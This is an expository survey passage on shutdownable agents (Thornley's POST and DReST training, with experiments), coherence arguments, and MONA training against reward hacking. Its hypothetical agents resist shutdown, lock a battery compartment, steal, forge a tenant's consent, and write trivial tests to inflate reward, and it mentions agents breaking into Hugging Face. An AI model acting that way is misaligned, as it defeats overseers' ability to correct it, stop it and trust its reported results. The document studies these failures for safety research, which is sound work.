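Most of the theorems that place value on states assume that an agent can compare any two options. This assumption, called completeness, is the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Since 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that a capable agent need not satisfy it. He has also proposed using the resulting gaps in an agent's preferences to keep the agent from resisting shutdown.

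### A gap is not a tie

An agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always has to take one of two options. It may pick at random because it is indifferent, or because it can't rank the options. Slightly improving one option distinguishes these cases. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes with ten dollars in each will always take the one that gets an extra dollar. An agent that can't rank the options has what decision theorists call a preferential gap, and it may still pick either one after the improvement.

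Under Thornley's definition, which concerns only behaviour, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. In his example, he picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but he always takes mint with chips over plain mint. No utility function on flavours fits these choices, because pistachio would have to have the same utility as each of the mint flavours, while mint with chips would have to have a higher utility than plain mint.

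### The money pump and a rule that blocks it

A seller can try to exploit such a gap. Suppose a customer with these tastes is holding mint with chips.

1. The seller offers pistachio in exchange. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. The seller then offers plain mint for the pistachio. Again she has no preference, and again she may accept.

She now has plain mint, although she prefers mint with chips and could have kept it. This can happen even if she knew about both offers from the start.

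The customer with cyclic preferences ended up worse off by following her preferences at every step. This customer could refuse either offer without going against any preference, so the pump works only if she happens to accept both. If she tosses a coin each time, that happens one time in four. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After trading mint with chips for pistachio, she refuses the plain mint and keeps the pistachio.

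Thornley argued in 2023 that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It prefers B, but B is worse than A, so the rule requires C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned A down. If it couldn't foresee the offers, one can blame the loss on ignorance rather than on the gap in its preferences.

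Sami Petersen published a formal version of this defence in the same year, under the title *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

The objection affects more than one axiom, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had cited, makes the same assumption. Thornley concluded that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses.

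### Whether the gaps survive

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected agents to notice the danger of money pumps and fill the gaps in their preferences in advance. Thornley replies that an agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because what the agent is willing to choose then depends on what happened in the past. Thornley answers that such irrationality matters little in an artificial agent, as long as its designers can train it to keep to a plan.

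Critics can also reply that an agent that follows the rule comes to act as if its preferences were complete. After the customer has given up mint with chips, she always keeps pistachio when offered plain mint, as if she preferred pistachio. The more options she turns down, the more of her choices the rule determines, but which option it makes her choose depends on the order of the offers. Suppose another customer with the same tastes starts with pistachio with nuts, which she prefers to plain pistachio, and swaps it for plain mint. She will then refuse plain pistachio, as if she preferred mint. Someone who knew only the customers' tastes could not have predicted this difference.

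In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argued that a capable agent might not avoid exploitation, because doing so may cost more than it saves. If a trader who can exploit the agent turns up once in a thousand days and takes a dollar, the agent loses a tenth of a cent a day on average, so it would be foolish to spend a cent a day checking its preferences for gaps. This argument is weaker for an agent that deals with many clever traders every day, since they would look for gaps and exploit them repeatedly.

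### Why a gap might protect the off switch

The shutdown-button problem is hard because the agent is neutral between shutdown and normal work only if they are exactly tied, and any change in its prospects breaks the tie. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences between the two, improving one option need not make the agent prefer it.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Thornley's own theorem about the difficulty of the problem assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that dislikes tampering, even if its preferences are complete, so preferential gaps are not the only way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants from what it wants once someone has asked it to stop. For example, his dog would rather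 eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to.

Thornley agrees that designers should try to make agents averse to resisting shutdown, but he doubts they will reliably succeed. What counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, it includes avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user but not by pleasing the user. He wants an additional line of defence that is simple enough to train even if the agent learns the wrong goals. This is his main difference from Byrnes, whose agent has to learn the concept of people remaining in control.

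Thornley's condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. The condition has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, a POST-agent that wants paperclips prefers making nine in two steps to eight in two steps, but has no preference between making nine in two steps and a million in three. This gap is much wider than the one in the ice cream example, where enough raisins in the mint would make Thornley choose pistachio. No improvement can make a POST-agent prefer a trajectory of one length to a trajectory of another.

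### From trajectories to uncertain choices

By Thornley's definition, an agent without a preference chooses at random, so one might expect a POST-agent to choose at random whether to resist shutdown. He answers that real agents are never certain how long a trajectory will be. Resisting shutdown might make a late one 99% likely, and allowing it might make an early one 99% likely, but both remain possible whichever the agent does. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that probability, whatever it observed, and Thornley thinks no competent agent would reason like that.

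The agent's preferences between lotteries over trajectories are therefore what matter in practice. Thornley argues that a POST-agent will have preferences only between lotteries in which exactly the same trajectory lengths are possible. When two lotteries have no possible length in common, the lack of a preference follows from the principle that an agent shouldn't prefer one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

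The case where the lengths partly overlap is harder to prove. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proves it with six lotteries. The agent wants money for its user, and each lottery's outcome depends on which of three equally likely states the world is in.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, one step | $3, one step | $3, one step |
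| B | $2, one step | $2, one step | $5, two steps |
| C | $1, one step | $4, two steps | $4, two steps |
| D | $3, two steps | $3, two steps | $3, two steps |
| E | $5, one step | $2, two steps | $2, two steps |
| F | $4, one step | $4, one step | $1, two steps |

Lottery A gives a better result than B in the first two states. In the third and last state, the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference between the results. If the agent preferred A to B on this basis, it would by the same reasoning prefer B to C, and so on down the table until it preferred F to A. These preferences would form a cycle. The proof assumes that an agent with any preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap would have clear-cut ones like these, so an agent that avoids cyclic preferences has no preferences between such lotteries.

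The next assumption is that an agent won't give up anything to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which flavour a customer gets, and she has no preference between the flavours, she won't bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Together with the result about lotteries, this assumption implies that the agent never gives up anything to make one trajectory length more likely than another, which Thornley calls neutrality.

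His paperclip example shows how neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent that resists gives up one paperclip but becomes much more likely to run for a second step.

| Choice | Chance of one step | Paperclips if one step | Chance of two steps | Paperclips if two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

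An ordinary paperclip maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown, whereas a neutral agent compares the choices at each length separately. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether the run lasts one step or two, so the neutral agent allows it. The result holds whenever resisting leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal.

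### Ignoring the probability of each length

Neutrality alone doesn't determine which option an agent chooses when one is better for short runs and the other for long ones. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can either earn $1 in the first step or invest and earn $3 in the second. Taking the $1 is better if the run lasts one step, and investing is better if it lasts two. A useful agent should normally invest.

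With further conditions, including transitivity and a weakened form of independence, Thornley proves a stronger theorem. Give the agent a separate utility function for each length, and let u₁(X) be the expected utility of lottery X if the run lasts one step, u₂(X) if it lasts two, and so on. When two lotteries leave the same lengths possible, the agent always chooses X over Y if

u₁(X) + u₂(X) + … > u₁(Y) + u₂(Y) + …

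The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths. With equal weight on each length, investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. Designers can change the weights through training. If a dollar counted nine times as much in a one-step run, taking it now would score 9 + 1 = 10, so the agent would no longer invest.

Such an agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain that they can't change their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for retirement if they expected to live long, but wouldn't pay for safer brakes. The agent doesn't have to share this false belief, because it can know exactly how to delay its shutdown and still place no value on doing so.

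The theorem also bears on the argument that preference gaps eventually disappear. It implies that the agent's preferences are complete over all lotteries that leave the same trajectory lengths possible. Thornley points out that if a POST-agent faces only these choices in practice, its preferences are complete once it is deployed. The gaps matter during training, when they determine what the agent later ignores.

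A neutral agent is still not an ordinary expected utility maximiser, because it violates independence. Mixing the same third lottery into both options can reverse its choice, since this changes the average result for runs of a given length. Money pumps that exploit this violation might therefore give the agent a reason to change its preferences. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult and to use up resources. He thinks a neutral agent would make them in the way that uses the fewest resources, and that people would probably notice.

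### Rewarding variety

Standard training tends to produce agents without gaps. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that always takes the same action in each state is among the best, so a fully trained agent may never choose at random. Thornley and his co-authors therefore hide some information from the agent. It goes through the same small world many times in a series of short runs, and can't remember or observe which lengths it chose before. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in the i-th run is

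λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each time the agent repeats a length, the reward for choosing it again falls. The researchers call this a Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

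With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 in the first run, and in the second it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent with a memory would alternate, but this one can't tell the runs apart, so it does best by choosing each length with probability 1/2. Over a series of 64 runs, an agent that collects the best coins but always chooses the same length earns about 19 points. One that collects the best coins and chooses between the lengths at random, with equal probability, earns about 67 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of two or more runs, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses all the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

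Their main experiment, in the May 2026 version of the paper, uses a small grid with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent moves up, down, left or right. A run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a square with a button that adds four more. In a short run, the best it can do is collect the coin worth 2, and in a long run, the coin worth 3. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a default reward equal to the value of each coin collected. All twenty learned with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely, and stored their policies in a table instead of a neural network. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs.

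The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit if the agent chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.199 ± 0.043 | 0.9364 ± 0.0096 |
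| DReST | 0.9945 ± 0.0052 | 0.900 ± 0.011 |

The figures are averages and standard deviations over ten agents. A neutrality of 0.199 means choosing the same length about 97% of the time. The default agents nearly always pressed the button to get more time, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time and usually collected the best coin whether or not they pressed it.

Dividing by m makes the best reward equal for both lengths, but designers of a more capable system may not know m. In a second test, the researchers left out the division and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality was above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 still allows an agent to choose one length 89% of the time. The researchers argue that this would be enough, because an agent willing to let unequal odds decide the length has no more reason to give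 anything up to change those odds than an agent with equal odds.

### How much the experiments establish

The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, so the researchers say that making agents shutdownable reduces performance only slightly in this setting. But they measure usefulness relative to the run length the agent chose, which leaves out the coins it loses by choosing short runs. If both kinds of agent played perfectly, the default agent would collect 3 coins in every run and the DReST agent would average 2.5. The researchers chose this measure because rewarding the higher total would teach the agent to prefer long runs. An agent in the real world might not face this loss, because it would be choosing between lotteries that leave the same lengths possible. Thorstad is less optimistic and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly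 reduce performance.

The experiment also doesn't test whether an agent will resist shutdown. These agents delay it half the time, as they were trained to. They are supposed to stop when the outcome is uncertain and delay requires a sacrifice, but this prediction depends on the principle that they won't give anything up to change the odds of each trajectory length. Thornley and colleagues argue that training for competence should produce this behavior, because an agent that makes a sacrifice to make one length more likely could have achieved the same shift without one, by changing how often it chooses that length when it can choose freely. They call the argument somewhat speculative and plan to test it on agents built from language models, and in grids where a button delays shutdown only some of the time.

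The experiments also used a separately trained agent for each grid, so the results don't show that neutrality carries over to new situations. Training a more capable agent to be neutral could fail for the same reasons as training it to have good goals. Thornley hopes neutrality is easier to learn because it is much simpler than good goals.

### Theft, luck and a factory on the button

A neutral agent, which ignores its chance of being shut down, can be reckless. Suppose it can either earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down after the first step, or steal $2 for the user, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it is still running, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing brings in $2 instead of $1 if the agent is shut down and $102 instead of $101 if it isn't, so the agent steals. The user then gets $3 on average instead of $100.

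Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about obeying the law as well as making money. In his view, developers need to get only neutrality right at the first attempt and can correct the rest later. This is a considerable advantage if the first theft does limited harm, but it helps less if nobody can undo the reckless act.

The agent might also resist because it takes a long run as evidence of its own abilities. In the paperclip example, suppose resisting and surviving would be a sign that the agent is powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the second step. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips in a short run and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown gives 1 and 3. With equal weights, the totals are 10 and 4, so the agent resists. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer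 a feeble attempt. In his example, such an attempt raises the chance of a second step only from 10% to 10.01%.

The indifferent agent of 2015 built an arm to press its own button after bad news. A neutral agent can gain in a similar way by building a machine that will keep it running if the news is good, which raises the average result among long runs. In Thornley's example, that average rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while a short run still yields $2. If the machine costs a dollar, the agent no longer builds it. The defence again depends on people making such arrangements expensive or easy to detect.

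Finally, an agent can block its shutdown button by accident. A paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the button because that is the best site. Neutrality gives it no reason to build elsewhere, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down. The agent might also create other agents to help it. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and he expects it to be hard for the agent to make capable helpers that aren't. POST also doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button or accept changes to its goals, both of which Soares and colleagues included in corrigibility.

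### Obstacles other than shutdown

A POST-agent would be useless if it took no care to avoid any kind of interruption. A robot that collects rubbish, for example, shouldn't walk into traffic. Thornley therefore suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. Suppose the signal will come at the fifth step whatever the robot does. If the robot crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of earning 4 points or being hit and earning 0, for an average of 2. If it waits one step for the road to clear, it earns 3. All these trajectories have the same length, even if a car destroys the robot before the signal comes, so the robot compares them as usual and waits.

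The same calculation applies when the obstacle is a person. Suppose someone plans to remove the robot's battery after the first step without sending the signal. The robot can earn 1 point before that happens, or spend the first step locking the battery compartment and earn 3 points afterwards, so it locks the compartment. Designers could count removing the battery as shutdown, but the more kinds of interruption they include, the fewer accidents the robot will take care to avoid.

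POST hardly restricts what an agent prefers among trajectories of equal length, so a POST-agent may still steer the world into a small set of states within any given length. Thornley's paperclip maker, for example, satisfies POST. In the Bit Universe, a POST-agent that wants 1s in the first region still burns the second region for energy if each possible length gives it enough time, whatever it believes about when shutdown will come. It won't use resources to keep people away from the shutdown button, but it also won't wait for them to press it, and pressing it afterwards doesn't restore the region.

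## Whether training for results produces agents that care only about outcomes, 2022 to 2026

Thornley could stipulate that the agents in his examples want paperclips or money, but a real AI system gets its wants, if it has any, from training. Since about 2022, people who expect capable AI to steer the future have argued less from theorems about rational choice and more from what developers reward. Shah's 2018 post, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, does not rule out this kind of argument, because Shah objected only to inferring goals from intelligence alone.

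### Plans and obstacles

Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* avoids relying on utility functions. It concerns AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans towards objectives, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. A system can do all this with inconsistent preferences, as people do. Carlsmith expects developers to have strong incentives to build such planners, because many useful jobs require planning and the available training methods may favour it. Planning may also emerge unintentionally as systems become more sophisticated. If a planner has an objective its makers didn't intend, power will usually help it achieve that objective.

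The twitching robot is not a counterexample to this argument, because it makes no plans. But an agent can plan how to keep a promise, and may turn down power that it could get only by breaking one. Carlsmith's argument therefore still depends on how much the system cares about results compared with anything else.

Nate Soares argued more directly for a link between useful work and wants in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. By "wanting" he means only that a system can be seen to keep heading back towards the same target whatever gets in its way. A large engineering project runs into problems that no initial plan foresees, so a system that can finish one must keep finding ways round them. Soares thought the AI systems of the time showed few signs of wanting for the same reason that they were poor at long tasks.

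This is close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, and it too leaves open whether the system would resist people as well as other obstacles. That may depend on its training. Suppose a building firm trains a system on many projects, and in one out of ten the neighbours refuse a permission the work requires. A system that accepts refusals finishes at most nine out of ten projects, while one that gets round them might finish all ten. If the firm rewards finished projects and checks nothing else, training favours the system that gets round people.

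### Yudkowsky's answer to Shah

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that the objection does not account for how the coherence argument works. After retelling the story of circular fruit trades, he argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, he added, which is why they mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

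One could object, based on Shah's construction, that the agent might have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning would "crush out" such preferences. As an example, he cited OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He thought agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to do this.

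The heated room example shows which preferences this kind of training removes. Suppose a developer grades only the final temperature, with 10 points for 20 degrees and 5 for 19. Agent B prefers to leave the heater off in the first step, but with three steps it still reaches 20 degrees and gets the same grade as agent A, so the grades give training no signal to change that preference. With two steps and a strong enough preference, agent B ends at 19 degrees and gets 5 points to agent A's 10. Training then pushes against the preference, with a strength that depends on how often time is short. If that happens on one evening in a hundred, waiting lowers agent B's average grade by 0.05 points an evening.

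The developer could also let the tenant add 6 points whenever the heater stays off in the first step. On a short evening, waiting and then heating would earn 11 points, compared with 10 for heating twice, so training would strengthen the preference. Yudkowsky's argument works well against preferences that lower the grade and bring nothing in return, such as a taste for circular trades. It also works against asking permission, if asking has a downside and the grader doesn't reward it.

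### An argument in two parts

The first reply divided the case for danger into two claims. The first, which has to be supported with a stated reason, is that outcomes are what matter to the agent. The second is that if they are, a highly competent agent will seek power, resist shutdown and so on. On this reading, Shah's point is that the case needs the first claim, as agents like the twitching robot show.

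The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had now given a valid reason for the first part. Developers do train AI systems on outcomes, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by running code the model wrote. The commenter had a "very strong default expectation" that powerful AI will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem rules out the alternative, and the commenter thought this possibility was important for AI safety research. They suspected that Yudkowsky had overlooked it in his earlier writing, where he tended to assume without argument that outcomes matter to the agent.

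Another reader saw little left to dispute, because Shah had accepted that a system that maximises its total reward would be dangerous, and the reader thought that current training roughly aims to produce such systems. When Shah wrote the post, he doubted that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, would lead to general AI. He later thought this more likely and became more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, though he still didn't think it was clear that such training produces them.

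Much of the remaining exchange was about the meaning of "coherence arguments". One participant said that the term covers a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, and that critics were defining it narrowly to make it easy to attack. The participant added that critics who wanted the narrow meaning should at least offer another name for the wider class. The commenter who had divided the argument answered that Yudkowsky was combining a forecast with a theory. The forecast is that developers will keep training AI systems on long tasks with checkable results, which selects for systems that are good at steering towards outcomes. The theory is that such systems will act like consistent utility maximisers. The commenter thought people had always used "coherence argument" for the theory alone.

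AI Impacts' 2021 definition supports the narrower usage, since it mentions neither developers nor training. Grace wrote in the same year of a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is closer to the wider usage. The choice of usage affects how confident one should be in the conclusion, because a forecast about training, unlike a theorem about consistent choice, could fail if developers find a method they like better.

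### Traders who want funny prices

The same commenter imagined a pretend stock market in a school to show how much depends on what people want. The pupils want the share prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 or 666, and don't care how much play money they end up with. A theory that assumes traders want money would fail badly here, because the pupils would ignore many obvious ways to make a profit.

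The opposing participant answered that these pupils would soon run out of money. If each starts with $100 and loses $10 every time they push a price to a funny number, they can't trade after ten such trades, and prices then depend on the traders who won their money. Any random variation in how people trade therefore moves the market towards consistent behaviour, even if nobody cares about being consistent.

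This is a good answer for markets, where losses build up and a trader needs money to keep playing. An AI system in training usually gets a fresh start in each episode, so a loss in one doesn't prevent it from acting in the next. The grade therefore has to discourage the behavior that bankruptcy would eliminate in the classroom. Jokes such as a price of 666 will become rarer if the teacher grades the pupils on how much money they have, but not if the teacher gives extra marks for them. The commenter replied that whether AI systems will care only about outcomes is the question in dispute, so an example that selects for money can't settle it.

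### Three routes to caring only about outcomes

A year earlier, in *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes wrote that he strongly expects a superintelligent AI to care about the future to some extent, because the best way to accomplish ambitious things is to want them to happen. He then considered three arguments that it will care about nothing else: competition between AI systems, competition between the preferences inside one system, and training.

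AIs that care only about results might take over if they can beat AIs that also care about other things. Byrnes doesn't find this argument strong because he expects a single AI to get far enough ahead to prevent any rival from appearing, which it could do without caring only about results. The mathematician John von Neumann, like everyone else, cared about more than results, yet Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million very fast copies of von Neumann, linked by telepathy, could keep all rivals from existing. Byrnes's answer is less useful if many companies run systems of similar ability for years, since small disadvantages then have time to matter.

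Byrnes thinks it is probably wrong, or at least overstated, that a system's preferences about the future would gradually defeat its other preferences as it reflects on what it wants, though he is somewhat unsure. He objects to treating "optimization pressure" as an outside force acting on the AI, arguing that a superintelligent AI will optimise something if it wants to, using methods it wants to use. He also objects to the picture of an AI that grudgingly follows rules while searching for loopholes, because someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence into being one.

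A commenter thought this missed the point, because an agent with a rule and several goals looks for ways to achieve all the goals without breaking the rule. An outsider may call one of these ways a loophole, but to the agent it is a clever solution. The commenter compared a real preference about one's own actions to disgust at picking up insects. People who feel this disgust may want to keep it, but they are happy for someone else to pick up the insects. Similarly, an AI that won't commit murder itself might build a successor that will. By contrast, an AI that wants more people to be alive has a reason to give its successor the same goal.

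Byrnes replied that some preferences about how things happen don't mention the agent. An AI might want people to keep power continuously, and it could pass this preference on to a successor as easily as it could pass on a wish for more human lives. He was less certain about preferences that do mention the agent, such as wanting to be a good friend. People have a notion of responsibility that covers these cases, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. Byrnes didn't know whether an AI's version of that notion would have loopholes, or whether it would survive much philosophical reflection.

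The commenter thought his own honesty and loyalty were mostly about consequences. Before acting, he asked whether the other person would end up better off by their own standards and whether they understood what he was doing. His rules, such as respecting people's privacy, mainly protected him from talking himself into plans that would hurt someone. If an AI's rules also rest on its concern for results, it will keep them only as long as it thinks they are useful.

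Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. Training selects for models that get high reward, and in the limit, the highest reward goes to a model that plans explicitly to get it and cares about nothing else. He thinks this is a real danger for the kind of AI he expects, which learns by reinforcement as he believes the brain does. But he thinks the danger depends on what the reward function responds to. The usual kind, which he calls "behaviorist", responds only to the system's visible behavior and its results. He contrasts it with the kind that he thinks gives people compassion and a wish to follow norms. If he is right about people, a reward function that produces more than a concern for results probably exists, but nobody yet knows how to write it.

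### How much of a language model comes from reward

The argument from training assumes that reward shapes most of what a system does. Byrnes doesn't think this was true of the language models he wrote about in 2025, because they got most of their abilities by learning to continue text written by people. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for the chance that a model answers correctly when asked for a difficult proof.

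| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting network | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | – |
| After learning from text | 0.1% | 156 |
| After feedback from people or AI | 1% | 3 |
| After verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 |

By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, shown in the last column, learning from text accounts for 95% of the total. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly chooses between patterns the model already has. When people are nice to each other in ordinary writing, it usually isn't part of a ruthless plan, so a model that imitates them will mostly be nice in the same way.

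But the last five bits matter more than their share suggests, since five bits are enough to pick out one pattern in 32. Byrnes describes the effect with three pie charts, to which we can add invented numbers. Suppose that after a model learns from text, 60% of its behaviour is nice and stays nice, 10% is nice only until there is something to gain by betrayal, and 30% is grumpy or confused. Raters who reward niceness remove the last part, but they can't distinguish the first two, so the shares become 86% and 14%. Verifiable rewards then favour whatever succeeds at the task. If that makes the treacherous behaviour three times as common relative to the reliably nice behaviour, the shares become 67% nice and 33% treacherous.

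Byrnes based the charts on his general argument and on heavy users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. He admits that some of the cheating came from faulty training environments that let models succeed by cheating, and he expects developers to fix these. In his view, training with verifiable rewards makes models more competent but also increases the share of their behaviour that is treacherous. Better methods could reduce this increase, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

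Byrnes thinks the AI he expects in future would have no nice behaviour to begin with. Suppose someone without social instincts sees Ahmed queue for a few minutes and get an ice cream. They learn that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if they like ice cream, but they feel no wish to copy him. An AI that learned only from rewards would likewise watch people as a source of facts. Byrnes thinks language models would come to resemble such an AI if developers relied much more on reward and much less on human text.

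### Being graded on a result and wanting it

A system trained entirely on outcomes may not come to value those outcomes, as Turner had pointed out about reward. Evolution is the most familiar example. It favoured people who left descendants, but it did so by producing drives such as hunger and sexual desire, and people developed their own aims from these drives and their experience.

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects AI to have the same two steps between the process that selects it and its behaviour. Byrnes expects only one, because programmers will write the reward function directly, whereas evolution had to shape the drives by trial and error. He thinks one step is probably better than two, but adds that nobody knows what reward function would produce an AI that wouldn't try to kill everyone.

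A discussion about chess programs under Shah's post shows how far grading and wanting can come apart. One commenter pointed out that chess and Go programs had become better than any person without ever trying to shut down other programs on the computer to get more computing power. Another answered that a program such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, could learn to do this without having any such aim:

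1. The program looks at so many positions early in the game that the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system closes other programs to free some.
3. The chess program uses the extra memory to search more positions, and wins more often.
4. Training therefore strengthens its habit of searching widely at the start.

The program has no representation of the other programs. The commenter compared it to an evolved program for noughts and crosses that learned to create a board so large that its opponents crashed. In both cases, training on results produces harmful behaviour without the system having to want the harm or more memory.

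One could test whether a chess program wants memory or only has a habit of acquiring it by changing the operating system to close the program when memory runs out. A program with only the habit would keep triggering its own shutdown until further training removed the habit. An agent that wanted memory and understood the change would stop at once and look for another way to get some. The narrow-outcome claim is about the second kind of agent, because only that kind will keep pursuing its target in situations its training never covered.

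An agent can also be more dangerous than its rewarded behavior suggests, because it may come to value something other than that behavior. A developer might reward an agent for asking a tenant's permission before it heats a room, hoping that it will come to value permission. It might instead come to value the extra points, or the record that earns them, and forge the tenant's consent when it gets the chance. People who expect trouble from training on outcomes can't assume that training on conduct would remove it.

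One of Byrnes's commenters gave a different reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes, based on what people will want those systems to do. A system that is useful for some set of tasks, and stays useful across a very wide range of obstacles, probably has goals that concern the results of those tasks. The commenter would use coherence arguments only after narrowing the possible goals in this way, to justify modelling the system as a maximiser of expected utility. This argument relies much less on the theorem and depends mostly on whether useful and general systems could work some other way.

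### A trader who makes only the legal trades

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, an essay from the same online debate, describes one such system. An agent works out what trade a pure profit-maximiser would make, and makes that trade if it is legal. It could earn a great deal and be very useful to its owners. But it doesn't care only about profit, because it accepts whatever profit the legal opportunities allow.

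The agent also avoids one of the problems with rules, at least in this simple form. Suppose it has three possible trades on a given day.

| Trade | Profit | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Use stolen information | 100 | No |
| Exploit a gap in the law at savers' expense | 60 | Yes |
| Buy an undervalued share | 20 | Yes |

A trader that searches for the most profitable legal trade exploits the gap in the law. The copying agent works out what a pure profit-maximiser would do, finds that it would use the stolen information, and does nothing. The agent gives up 60 points of profit, but it doesn't search for gaps in the law, because the imagined profit-maximiser doesn't care about the law. When the stolen information isn't available, though, the profit-maximiser's best trade is the one that exploits savers, and the agent copies it.

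Copying part of a plan can also go wrong. A profit-maximiser might buy shares on Monday, spread a false rumour on Tuesday and sell on Wednesday. An agent that copied this plan but checked the legality of each action separately would buy the shares, refuse to spread the rumour, and perhaps sell at a loss. To avoid this, it would have to check whole plans, which would require a way to judge the legality of plans too complicated for its owners to follow.

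These are problems with how well the agent works, and they don't restore the claim that a useful agent must care only about outcomes. In another exchange, a defender of coherence arguments accepted that the arguments assume a goal about the future, though the goal can cover many moments or a long period. On this account, the arguments fail only when an agent's preferences about its immediate actions are stronger than any it has about the future those actions affect. The trading agent has such preferences, because no amount of profit would make it break the law. Whether training would produce an agent like this if its developers graded it on profit is an open question, since a trader that ignores the law scores higher whenever an illegal trade is profitable and nobody notices.

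### Training one step at a time

Developers could instead change what they grade. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, proposed a method called MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An early action can therefore earn a high score by setting up a later reward, even in a way that the developers would have objected to had they understood it. Under MONA, each action gets only its own immediate reward plus an overseer's approval:

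score for the step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer may think far ahead when scoring an action, but what happens later doesn't change the score. So the agent can learn to follow long plans that the overseer understands, but it gets no reward for discovering a long plan that works for reasons the overseer can't see.

The researchers tested this in three settings. In one, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes them. To see why the training method matters, suppose the model's programs pass thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time, and that an overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 0.8 and trivial tests 0.3.

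| First step | Later reward | Approval | Score in ordinary training | Score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Write trivial tests | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training rewards trivial tests because they make the second step easier. In the experiment, the model trained this way learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward went up while its programs got worse. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this.

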